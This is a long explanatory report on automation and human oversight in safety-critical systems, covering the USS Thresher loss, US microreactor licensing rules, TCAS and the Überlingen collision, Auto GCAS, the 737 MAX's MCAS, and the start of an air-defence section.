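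If the pumps did stop, the scram responded to a real loss of the reactor's normal flow of cooling water. The shutdown protected the reactor but took away the submarine's main power while the vessel was too heavy and at its greatest permitted depth. The court calculated that after a scram at 9:11, normal propulsion could not have returned before the hull collapsed. A small electric motor could run from the battery, but it could move the ship at only about 5 knots.

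The crew's procedure then made things worse by requiring them to shut off the steam to the engine room after a scram, which stopped the main engines and the generators. Yet Rickover told the court that his staff had already worked out how to use the heat left in a reactor after a scram to drive a ship for a few minutes, and that this heat would produce enough steam to reach the surface.

*Thresher*'s crew did not have permission to use the procedure. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (2023), Rickover had approved it only for the missile submarine USS *George Washington*. A captain who had served on that ship recalled, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute (2020), that standing orders forbade the crew to shut off the steam in certain conditions, such as at depth. The volunteer team has found nothing in the released records to explain why *Thresher*, the Navy's deepest-diving submarine,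 had to follow the older rule.

The crew had no choice over the automatic reactor shutdown. They could physically control the steam, but the written procedure specified what to do with it. Rickover maintained that a crew could override reactor procedures to save the ship, though others disputed this. Seven minutes was little time to decide whether to override them, particularly for people trained to follow procedures exactly. British civil operators are under a similar constraint, since they may not cancel a correct safety action, but a reactor shutdown does not put them at risk of sinking.

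The Navy required the ballast system to hold enough compressed air to blow all the main tanks twice at periscope depth, and did not change the requirement for ships that dived deeper. Before 1963 it had tested such systems only for a few seconds in shallow water. To find out why *Thresher*'s system had failed, the court ordered a longer test on her sister ship *Tinosa*, which was still at the shipyard. The air cooled as it expanded, and moisture in it froze on strainers that the shipyard had fitted to keep dirt out of the valves.

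The court reported that ice blocked and burst the strainers in about 30 seconds. But Zack Pate, the officer who supervised the test, later said that the air stopped and started every few seconds for six minutes and pushed out a tenth of the water it should have removed. By either account, *Thresher* could not have relied on its ballast system.

The loss of electrical power further restricted the air supply. Three air banks closed automatically and another opened slowly, so the crew could not blow the tanks for 10 to 50 seconds. Unlike a power station's control rods, which move to a safe position when power fails, *Thresher*'s air valves moved to the position that was dangerous at depth. The court advised changing the design so that the valves would stay open if power failed.

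### Flooding or an electrical fault

The court thought the loss of *Thresher* began when a pipe between 2 and 5 inches wide burst in the engine room, and that the water then caused an electrical failure and a scram. Flooding was a reasonable suspicion. The previous captain had written in November 1962 that the ship's most dangerous condition was "the danger of salt water flooding while at or near test depth". The shipyard had used ultrasound to test only 145 of the older silver-brazed pipe joints, out of more than 3,000, and nearly 14% had failed. If the untested joints failed at the same rate, about 400 were below standard, though a substandard joint was not necessarily about to burst.

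The court also calculated how fast water could come in. At 700 feet, a 2-inch hole lets in 7.9 tons a minute, and the pump and air system together could remove 13.5 tons a minute. A 4-inch hole lets in four times as much water, about 32 tons a minute. Inflow grows with the square root of depth, so at 1,300 feet the 2-inch hole would let in nearly 11 tons a minute, while the air system would remove less than it could at 700 feet.

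The court ran computer simulations with different assumptions to reconstruct the last minutes. In the one it considered most probable, water began to enter at 9:09 through a hole slightly wider than 4 inches. The crew ordered full speed and an upward angle half a minute later. The change in the pumps at 9:11 was a deliberate switch to slow speed, so the ship kept its propulsion until at least 9:12:30 and rose to about 750 feet. Then it lost power and sank.

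This reconstruction does not fit the messages well. *Thresher* reported a routine change of course at about 9:10, when a hole that size would have been letting in water for a minute. By 9:13, more than 100 tons of water would have come in, yet the crew spoke of "minor difficulties". However, a calm captain might understate a problem, and the first blowing noise suggests that something was already wrong by 9:10. The court itself warned that conjecture might be "stretched too far and become accepted as fact".

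The main rival account comes from acoustic analysis, particularly that of Bruce Rule, who testified to the court and later spent 42 years in naval intelligence. According to *Information and Security Issues Associated with the Loss of the USS THRESHER*, the frequency of the ship's electrical supply was unstable for two minutes before the main electrical circuit failed at 9:11. The pumps stopped and the reactor scrammed. The ship was already somewhat too heavy, and it sank to about 2,400 feet without flooding before the hull collapsed.

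Rule argues that a large jet of water would have made a strong, distinctive sound, and that the hydrophones did not record one. *Skylark*'s crew did not hear one either. The volunteer team, which favours this account, estimates that *Thresher* was about 20,000 pounds too heavy as it passed 1,300 feet, because of smaller leaks and a failure to pump out enough water on the way down. That is only as much water as a 2-inch hole would let in in about a minute.

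Nobody outside the Navy can check Rule's reading of the acoustic chart he showed the court, because the released records contain a different chart in its place. Rickover had an interest in whether the reactor had scrammed, because a scram would draw attention to his procedures. The team's 2020 article cites an official historian's account that Rickover and his staff called the pump evidence "very unsubstantial" and confronted the experts who had supported Rule, and that those experts then changed their testimony. Rule says they did so under pressure.

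The Navy still stands by the court's conclusions, but the released papers do not prove either account, so the first fault remains uncertain.

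## Small reactors designed to run with few or no operators

The US Navy keeps a trained crew within a few steps of each of its reactors. On land, several companies want to sell *microreactors* that could run with nobody on site. These produce from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts, while a large power station's reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat. A factory could build and fuel a microreactor and ship it to a mine, a remote town or a military base.

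Cost is one reason to leave out the crew. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. If each costs $150,000 a year, that one post adds $86 per megawatt-hour at a 1-megawatt plant, but only 9 cents at a 1,000-megawatt plant.

### From minutes to days

After the chain reaction stops, the fuel gives off heat at about 6% of full power. By a common approximation, this falls to about 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. How long a reactor can go without cooling depends on how much of this heat its materials can absorb.

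A large reactor might hold roughly 100 tonnes of uranium oxide fuel. Warming that fuel by 1,000 °C takes about 30 gigajoules, which the reactor produces in 10 seconds at full power. After shutdown, if all the cooling water were lost, decay heat from the fuel would supply that much in about 8 minutes. A 10-megawatt microreactor might have 20 tonnes of graphite around its fuel. Warming the graphite by 500 °C takes about 17 gigajoules, which the reactor produces in 1,700 seconds at full power. Decay heat would take about five days to supply that much, even if no heat escaped.

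Some heat does escape, and a small core has more surface area per megawatt than a large one. If the microreactor can lose 50 kilowatts to the surrounding air, then after about 16 hours it loses heat faster than the fuel produces it. By then the graphite is only a few tens of degrees hotter, and it begins to cool on its own, so an operator has no deadline to meet.

Stopping the chain reaction is still urgent, but physical effects and automatic equipment can do it. NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), a proposed rule known as Part 57, would require that a reactor's power fall naturally when its temperature rises. It would also require highly reliable passive cooling that works even if an earthquake or a power failure disables the main system.

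An engineer two days' journey away would arrive too late to help in an emergency at a large reactor, but could fly in early enough at a small reactor that allows days to respond. Fleming, Nyre-Yu and Luxat concluded in *Human Factors Considerations for Automating Microreactors* (2020), a report for the NRC, that human and automated tasks might become a secondary safety check at such plants.

In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role*, five NRC researchers (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) distinguish *inherent* safety, which comes from the physical properties of the materials, from *passive* safety, which comes from equipment that uses forces such as gravity. People build and maintain passive equipment, and they can make mistakes. For example, a technician might leave a valve closed and block the natural circulation that is supposed to cool the reactor.

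If something blocked the air around the invented microreactor, the 16 hours would no longer apply. The graphite would still allow about five days to find the fault, but a person or a sensor would have to detect it. Passive cooling makes an operator at the controls less important, but someone still has to inspect the valves and air ducts.

There is little experience with the new designs so far. *First advanced reactor criticality in the US announced at INL* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the company Antares achieved a chain reaction in its Mark-0 reactor at Idaho National Laboratory in June 2026. But this was a "zero-power" test, which produces almost no heat and so cannot show how well a reactor cools itself. *Safety Checks Approved for MARVEL Reactor* (gHale, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy's MARVEL microreactor, at the same laboratory, was due to start a chain reaction in December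 2026.

### Remote, automatic and learning systems

A reactor with no operator on site may still have a person making the decisions from somewhere else, which is called *remote operation*. A regulator would want to know how the data link could fail, who could break into it, and what the reactor would do if it lost the link. A microreactor with good passive cooling could simply shut down.

The regulator would also have to decide how many reactors one person may supervise. Suppose an operator supervises 20, and each needs attention 1% of the time. If their problems are independent, two or more reactors will need attention at once for about 150 hours a year. That may be tolerable if each problem can wait a day. But the calculation leaves out events that could affect all 20 together, such as a software fault or a storm.

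In *automatic operation*, equipment follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, such as the two-out-of-four vote that trips a large reactor. A regulator can read those rules, test them and require spare channels. Automating start-up, power changes and restarts mostly takes more of the same work, although the number of combinations to test grows quickly.

A *learning system* derives its rules from data, so inspectors can't check them line by line. Inspectors would need to know which conditions the data covered, how the system behaves outside them, and whether it keeps changing after approval. A sensible precaution is to keep the protection system separate from the learning controller, which could then adjust the power within limits but could not prevent a scram. Most of the controller's mistakes would then cost money rather than endanger anyone.

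American guidance has gaps even for automation that doesn't use machine learning. Dickerson and colleagues discuss *adaptive automation*, in which the machine takes on more or less of the work as conditions change, for example when the operator is overloaded. They cite an evaluation that found the NRC's guidance adequate for reviewing how such a system monitors the plant and detects failures, but not for reviewing what triggers a change in the division of work or how the operator's role shifts.

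### The American licensing rules

The older US rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a power reactor is running, and they set the crew size. The NRC (2026) announced an alternative, Part 53, on 25 March 2026. It took effect on 29 April, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association.

Part 53 lets a plant's owner propose a crew size and justify it by analysis, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains. It also creates a "generally licensed" operator for plants that can handle accidents without relying on human action. Unlike the older rules, it permits *load following*, in which an outside signal, such as one from the grid, automatically changes the plant's output.

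Part 57 would go further for the smallest reactors. It was still a proposal in late October 2026, and a presidential order required the final rule by 23 November. To qualify, a reactor could contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, plutonium and thorium, compared with 71 to 154 tonnes of fuel metal in the large reactors the NRC examined. The applicant would also have to show that a severe accident would expose nobody off site to more than 1 rem, roughly the dose from an abdominal CT scan.

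The staffing rules depend on how a plant meets that dose limit. If operators must act to keep the dose below 1 rem, the NRC would license each of them individually, as it does now. If the dose would stay below 1 rem without their action, the owner could use generally licensed operators. The owner would not need NRC approval for their training programme, but would have to examine them using NRC-approved methods and report their names once a year. They would not need the medical examination that individually licensed operators must pass.

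This test measures whether people are needed, not whether they could do harm. At Three Mile Island, the automatic injection would have protected the core if the operators had left it alone. The proposal does consider human error elsewhere, for example in deciding which plants need extra attention to control-room design. The NRC also expects operators at "operator-independent" plants to have little influence on any release of radioactivity. That is plausible for a very small core, but applicants should have to demonstrate it as carefully as they demonstrate the cooling.

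The NRC would still require these operators to be able to shut the reactor down immediately by hand. In an emergency, they could also authorise a departure from the plant's licence conditions if public safety required it, because the NRC "cannot predict every possible scenario". Their main safety role would be to handle unforeseen events, yet the proposal would not require a full simulator of the plant for their training, and the NRC expects that at some plants "very long periods" may pass between occasions for manual control.

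The NRC notes that members of a small crew at an isolated site may be reluctant to speak up about unsafe practices, and suggests that outsiders could observe them by video. It does not expect to station a full-time inspector at these plants.

The proposal covers remote and autonomous operation in much less detail. Applicants would have to describe the relevant design features, and the NRC asked the public for comments on both types of operation. Power Magazine reported that one licensed operator might be able to oversee a whole fleet of reactors. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that the rule's success will depend partly on its assumptions about remote and autonomous operation.

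### Military microreactors

Section 91(b) of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of War (as the government now calls the Department of Defense) authorise reactors for military use outside the usual NRC process, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Proposes Accelerated Licensing Pathway for DOE and DOW Authorized Reactor Designs*. The two best-known military projects have different regulators.

Project Pele is a prototype reactor that fits into shipping containers and is meant to supply 1 to 5 megawatts of electricity. BWXT began building its core in 2025. The Pentagon plans to test the reactor at Idaho National Laboratory, where the Department of Energy is responsible for authorising it. When the Pentagon first approached industry in 2019, it asked for a reactor that would stay safe without operators at the controls, with a small staff to monitor the plant, a role that would be called "on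 the loop" in the terms used for weapons.

In May 2025, an executive order directed the US Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028, with the Army as regulator. That October, the Army announced its Janus programme to put microreactors on American bases. Private companies are to own and operate the Janus reactors. This makes them responsible for providing operators, but it does not determine how many there will be or where they will work.

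Under this arrangement the Army is both the customer and the regulator. Congress ended a similar arrangement for civilian nuclear power in 1974 by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated it. The Army has good reason to want the reactors near its own soldiers to be safe, but it also has a deadline to meet.

In war, an enemy may jam the data link or attack the control centre, so a base can't count on a remote operator. Shutting down whenever the link fails would be safe for the reactor, but it would give the enemy an easy way to cut off the base's power. A base with diesel generators could accept that risk, but for one that relied on the reactor to run its air defences, losing power could be dangerous, much as it can be for a submarine. Such a base would probably want either a crew on site or a reactor that keeps running without a link.

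Test results from military reactors may soon count in civil licensing. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, reported that in October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule letting applicants for commercial licences use test data and analyses from reactors authorised by the Energy or War Department. The NRC will still judge the safety of each commercial project independently. It should look closely at who was on site during the tests, because good performance with a crew nearby does not show that a reactor can run well without one.

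### An incomplete handover

A highly automated reactor may still sometimes need a person to take over, and the handover can go wrong. In 2010, a transfer of the control rods from automatic to manual control was incomplete at Arkansas Nuclear One, a power station with two large reactors.

An operator who is wrong about which controls are automatic can misread what the reactor is doing. Suppose the operator believes that the rods are in manual and will stay where they are, but part of the system is still in automatic. When the reactor cools slightly, that part pulls the rods out to raise the power, and the operator starts looking for a fault that does not exist. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake, believing that the automatic system is still on when it is off. The operator may then wait for it to act while nobody is controlling the reactor.

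A good design would transfer all the linked functions together, or block the transfer and display the reason. It would also show who controls each function, based on the actual state of the equipment rather than the position of a switch. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the crew because it did not show the valve's actual position. Part 57 would adapt several requirements introduced after that accident.

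Remote operation makes handovers harder. The operator may be watching several reactors, may not have controlled this one by hand for years, and cannot hear or feel the plant. A display that lags by a few seconds could show that the operator has control while the automatic system still has it.

An emergency shutdown avoids most of these difficulties. The operator presses one button and the rods go in, with no need to share control. For a microreactor that cools itself, it would make sense to limit a remote operator to this action in an emergency and leave any restart to people who have had time to prepare.

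### AI in the control room

The NRC's 2023 AI strategy describes four levels of machine autonomy. At the lower two, the machine provides information or advice and a person decides. At the upper two, the machine decides, either under human supervision or with no human involvement.

The AI tools that nuclear plants were adopting in 2025 belonged to the lower levels, and many were meant for use outside the control room. Diablo Canyon in California, for example, uses a generative AI system made by Atomic Canyon to search technical documents. It can save an engineer hours of searching for an old maintenance record, but it does not operate any equipment.

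Computerised procedures are closer to the operator's job. Such a system can collect the readings a step calls for and check whether they meet the step's conditions. This does not require AI. Dickerson and colleagues point out that people still have to oversee the system. They also propose using language models earlier, to help designers divide the work between people and machines.

Researchers are trying to automate diagnosis as well. Argonne National Laboratory has developed a tool called PRO-AID that identifies faults by comparing sensor readings with a physical model of the plant, and uses a language model to explain the result to operators. Such a tool might have helped at Three Mile Island, but only if its model had included boiling outside the pressurizer.

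Other researchers have trained learning controllers to adjust the power of simulated reactors. These prototypes have authority to act only in simulation, and a simulator can leave out the failure that matters, as the one used for Salem's emergency procedure did. A safer way to gain experience would be to let such a system recommend actions at a real microreactor while a person or a conventional controller stays in charge. The operators would have hours or days to check each recommendation before acting on it.

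## Automatic safety systems in airliners and fighter aircraft

While the operators of a self-cooling microreactor may have days to deal with a fault, the pilots of two airliners on a collision course may have less than a minute and no safe state to fall back on. To avoid the collision, a person or a machine has to fly the right manoeuvre in time.

Airliners carry a system that tells pilots which manoeuvre to fly, but pilots usually fly it themselves. In 2014 the US Air Force began using a system that takes control of a fighter to keep it from hitting the ground. The Air Force credits this type of system with saving 15 aircraft. By contrast, an automatic function on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

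### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and altitude. It calculates the time left until another aircraft is closest by dividing the distance between the two by the speed at which they are closing. If two jets are each flying at 480 knots directly toward the other, they are closing at 960 knots and have 35 seconds left when they are 9.3 nautical miles apart.

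Two aircraft that converge slowly can be dangerously close while the calculated time is still long, so TCAS adjusts the calculation at short range. It also estimates when the aircraft will reach the same altitude and gives no order if they will pass far enough apart horizontally.

The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, lists typical timings for collision-avoidance alerts. A *traffic advisory* comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, so the crew can look for the other aircraft and get ready. A *resolution advisory*, an order to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, comes 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. The longer times apply at high altitude.

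To choose between climbing and descending, TCAS calculates how far apart the aircraft would be in each case. The target is a vertical distance of 300 to 700 feet, according to slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). If only one direction achieves this, TCAS selects it. If both do, it selects the one that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. TCAS reassesses the encounter every second and can strengthen or reverse an order.

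The calculation assumes that pilots start to respond within 5 seconds of the first order, and within 2.5 seconds if the order changes. They then pull up or push over at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity until they are climbing or descending, typically at 1,500 feet a minute. With 35 seconds' warning, a crew that responds like this moves about 700 feet before closest approach. With 15 seconds, it moves about 210 feet. A crew that takes 10 seconds to respond instead of 5 moves about 125 feet less in either case, which is more than half of the 210 feet.

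### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both had TCAS. One controller in Zurich, working alone, was responsible for both aircraft. The table lists events by the time left before the collision, based on the timeline in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

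| Seconds left | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tu-154 to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend |
| about 30 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tu-154 |
| 22 | TCAS orders the 757 to descend faster |
| 13 | The 757's crew tell the controller that they are in a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tu-154 to climb faster |
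| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The collision killed all 69 people on the Tu-154 and both pilots of the 757. The Tu-154 had just begun to descend when TCAS ordered it to climb. The co-pilot pointed this out, but another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, at "2 o'clock", when it was to their left, at about 10 o'clock, as Flight International reported. He did not know that TCAS had issued any orders, because controllers normally learn of them only from pilots.

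The controller's instruction to the Tu-154 would probably have worked if the 757 had stayed level. The Tu-154's TCAS order would have worked too, since the 757's crew were following theirs. The planes collided because the Tu-154's crew followed the controller while the 757's crew followed TCAS. The 757 descended about 1,100 feet in the 36 seconds before the collision. If the Tu-154's crew had ignored both instructions and stayed level, the 757 would probably have passed at least 700 feet below them.

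The rules at the time did not settle which instruction took priority. A letter from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, described the role of such systems as helping the pilot "in choosing the best course of action". The letter also pointed to guidance that manoeuvring against an order may reduce the separation, but it was in an attachment to a technical standard. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the investigators found the international rules ambiguous and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The report criticised Skyguide, the controller's employer, most.

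### The duty to follow TCAS

Pilots must now follow every TCAS order, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. For example, a stall warning takes precedence. If pilots cannot comply, they must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports a TCAS order, the controller must stop directing the aircraft involved until the conflict is over.

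Pilots still control the aircraft, since TCAS normally cannot move it, but the rule that they follow its instructions has removed most of their discretion. The best argument for the rule is that two crews who cannot talk to each other have to choose opposite manoeuvres within seconds. A pilot who improvises may do worse than one without TCAS, because the other aircraft's unit has already selected a manoeuvre to complement the expected one.

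Pilots object that many TCAS orders are unnecessary. Most orders come in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. TCAS has no data from the autopilot, so it cannot take account of a climbing aircraft's plan to level off 1,000 feet below another one. But EUROCONTROL warns that nobody can reliably judge at the time whether an order is necessary. A pilot who sees another aircraft through the window may be looking at the wrong one. Obeying an unneeded order usually changes an aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet, so the threshold for acting is very low.

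Compliance with TCAS orders is still poor. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar recordings from core European airspace for EUROCONTROL and found that orders are "often not flown correctly". A crew can fail to comply by responding too late or too gently, as well as by defying the order. The ACAS guide attributes poor compliance to misread displays, misheard orders, crews who give priority to the controller's instructions, and crews who choose their own manoeuvre. Michalski and Drozdowski also found aircraft flying every day with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives no orders.

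Automating the response to collision-avoidance orders would avoid many of these errors. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an article in the SKYbrary safety library, describes an Airbus option that lets the autopilot carry out the order. The crew would then be on the loop, supervising the autopilot and able to override it.

Engineers have also changed the software. According to the FAA, version 7.1 is better at reversing an order when both aircraft are climbing or descending together, as at Überlingen. It also replaces the order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with the clearer "Level off, level off". A 2025 European Union regulation requires larger airliners to carry either this version or its successor, ACAS Xa.

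### A fighter that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious. Accident investigators call this *controlled flight into terrain*. It accounts for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

A hard turn can drain enough blood from a pilot's brain to cause a blackout. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) gives an average of 12 seconds of incapacity followed by 15 seconds of recovery. A jet losing 600 feet a second from 15,800 feet reaches sea level in about 26 seconds. A pilot who blacks out at the start of such a dive needs 27 seconds on average to recover, which is too long to act on even a good warning.

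The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works without any response from the pilot. It uses the jet's position, speed and performance, along with a stored terrain map, to continuously predict the path of an emergency pull-up. If that path touches the terrain profile, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the system or switch it off.

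In a 45-degree dive at about 490 knots, a 5 g pull-up takes roughly 1,500 feet of height, and every second of delay adds another 580 feet. If a pilot needs three seconds to react to an alarm, the alarm has to sound more than 1,700 feet above the height at which an automatic system has to act. Fighter pilots often fly between those two heights on purpose, so the alarm would often be false. An automatic system can wait until almost any pilot who was awake and aware would already have pulled up, so the danger is more likely to be real when it acts.

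*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the designers determined when the system should intervene. Test pilots flew towards terrain and started a recovery when they reached their own limit of comfort. They rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The time between this limit and the last possible recovery became the "nuisance budget", the period in which the system could act without annoying a pilot. The designers measured it in seconds because height alone is a poor guide. At 500 feet, a pilot is comfortable in level flight but too low to recover from a steep dive.

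The system's designers gave it three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the mission, and avoid collisions. That order is sensible because pilots can switch the system off, and it saves nobody once they do. It also means the system will not prevent every crash. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes that had happened before.

Tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By itself, that record is consistent with a true failure rate as high as about one in 560.

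### Aircraft and pilots saved

In 2022 the Air Force credited automatic ground collision avoidance with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, a count that The Aviationist repeated in November 2025. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots saved in those F-16s. The F-22 has one seat, so the total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. Disorientation was the most common cause of these near-crashes.

Counting avoided crashes involves some judgement, but two cases from 2020 are convincing. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes F-16 pilots who lost consciousness at 15,800 and 17,000 feet. The system pulled their aircraft up at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both pilots woke during the manoeuvre and helped with it, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that they would have acted too late without the system.

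The US Navy has been slower to adopt the technology. Its Super Hornets had a system that warned the pilot and suggested how to recover, but the pilot had to fly the maneuver. The Navy acknowledged in its 2026 budget request that an automatic system could have prevented several fatal crashes over two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin installing one.

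### How pilots came to trust it

Before F-16 squadrons had much experience with the system, Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots cared most about false alarms. They liked that the manoeuvre matched their own training, and they liked the two arrow-shaped marks, called chevrons, that move toward each other on the display as the system gets closer to acting.

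*Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises a larger study, in which the Air Force Research Laboratory surveyed and interviewed ordinary F-16 pilots over three years between 2015 and 2018. The activation rate in the table appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic pull-up.

| Year of study | Survey | Interviews | Activation rate | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 pilots | 168 pilots | about 10% | Highly variable, moderate at best |
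| 2 | 100 pilots | 131 pilots | about 20% | Moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 pilots | 103 pilots | about 34% | Very high |

In the first year, many pilots knew little about the system and had heard about early errors. Some units flew with it switched off. Pilots' opinion of it improved after it saved a student who had blacked out and a video of the event spread among them. Training also helped, because pilots practised with a related function that let them start the recovery manoeuvre themselves and so knew what it felt like. In the second year they complained more about a new kind of unneeded activation, but by the third they understood the problem and a fix was coming.

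The study cannot separate the effect of the video from the effects of training or direct experience, because all three increased together. Fewer pilots took part each year, and those who disliked the system may have been less willing to answer. Still, pilots' trust grew along with the system's record and their knowledge of it, as one would expect if that trust was becoming better calibrated.

Near-universal trust can also be a warning sign. Lyons and colleagues had worried that pilots might fly more aggressively because they expected the system to save them, and might use the chevrons to judge how low they could go. By the third year, pilots were using the chevrons in training and operations for strafing (diving to fire guns at targets on the ground). A survey of trust cannot show whether this made a dangerous task safer or encouraged pilots to pull up later.

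### The 737 MAX

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because larger engines, mounted further forward, had changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS was meant to push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air and the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

The aircraft had two sensors for measuring this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa in March 2019, the sensor MCAS was using gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, and each time the pilots trimmed it back up, MCAS could start again a few seconds later. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off.

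Boeing had considered an unwanted activation of MCAS and expected the crew to deal with it within seconds. It assumed that pilots would recognise runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the tail surface keeps moving by itself, and gave them no specific training on MCAS, as Flying magazine reported. The usual remedy is to switch off the electric motor that moves the surface.

The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, examined this expectation in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the pilots in both accidents had not responded as Boeing and the FAA had expected, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). Besides triggering MCAS, the false reading set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing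 pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes a "cacophony of alarms" on the Ethiopian flight.

Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail's movement but not the faulty sensor or the alerts that came with it. The pilots in those tests therefore had an easier problem to diagnose than the accident crews. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make assumptions about how pilots would respond, without clear direction on how to consider several alerts at once. The NTSB made seven recommendations, including better ways to check these assumptions.

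The assumption that crews would cope made a single sensor look acceptable. In a hypothetical example, if the sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours and crews fail to cope with one in 10,000 of those failures, there is one accident in a billion hours. If crews fail to cope with half of them, there is one accident in 200,000 hours, which is 5,000 times as many. Real crews did about as badly, since two of the three known to have faced the fault on passenger flights crashed. The third crew, which had an extra pilot in the cockpit, landed safely after switching off the electric trim. It was flying the same Lion Air aircraft that crashed the next day.

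### What separates the successes from the failure

Auto GCAS and the original MCAS differed in several ways, so comparing them cannot establish which difference mattered most. TCAS helps narrow this down because it shares some of MCAS's weaknesses but has not caused similar accidents.

Auto GCAS relies on intervening at the last moment, which helps only if the system can detect when that moment has come. MCAS was also supposed to act only in a rare and dangerous condition, but a false reading made it act during an ordinary climb.

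Fighter pilots were more willing to leave Auto GCAS on because it rarely activated unnecessarily. MCAS also rarely activated in normal flight, so nuisance activations do not explain its failure, but airline pilots had no experience of it as a result. Crews consider many TCAS orders unnecessary, which probably contributes to poor compliance, though the orders are still worth obeying.

The lack of independent sensors is a stronger explanation. Comparing two sensors shows when they disagree, though not which one is wrong, and that is enough because the MAX can fly safely without MCAS. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, disables MCAS if they differ, and lets it act only once per event. But TCAS relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports, and Auto GCAS relies on a stored map, so they do not have a separate check on everything either.

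Errors by TCAS and Auto GCAS are easier to survive than errors by MCAS. An unneeded TCAS order usually moves the aircraft a few hundred feet, and the pilots can stop following it if it becomes dangerous. A false activation of Auto GCAS normally pitches the jet up for a few seconds and then returns control to the pilot. Even that could be dangerous in close formation, where some pilots switched the system off. A false activation of MCAS pushed an airliner's nose down repeatedly until the crew found the cause and switched off the trim motor.

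Pilots' knowledge matters, but it was not enough to save the Ethiopian aircraft. The Lion Air crew had probably never heard of MCAS. Before the Ethiopian crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines about the danger and the remedy. The Ethiopian crew switched off the electric trim, but they were flying too fast to move the tail surface by hand, and they apparently switched the trim back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

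The harm from a false activation and the pilot's role probably explain most of the difference. Auto GCAS takes over when the pilot has failed and otherwise leaves the flying to the pilot. Boeing's safety case for MCAS relied on the pilot to take over within seconds of a malfunction that was also setting off several alarms.

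## Air and missile defence

A false activation of a fighter's ground-collision system usually takes up a few seconds of flight. An air-defence crew may destroy an airliner if it fires on a false alarm, or lose its own ship if it ignores a real attack. If a missile could kill 300 sailors and a wrong shot could kill 300 passengers, the threshold for firing is about a 50% probability that the contact is hostile. The decision then depends heavily on how well the crew can tell an enemy from other air traffic.

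### From detection to assessment

An engagement has six steps: detecting, tracking, classifying, deciding, firing and assessing. A radar detects an object, and repeated measurements produce a *track*, which gives its position, speed, heading and altitude over time. The computer then classifies the object, for example as a ballistic missile, a hostile aircraft or an airliner. It compares the track with stored patterns and sends an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly military aircraft answer automatically. Airliners answer a civil version of the query. Failure to answer correctly may mean that an aircraft is hostile or that a friendly aircraft's equipment has failed.

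A person or a computer then decides whether to shoot. After the launch, someone has to assess whether the interceptor hit, because that determines whether to fire again.

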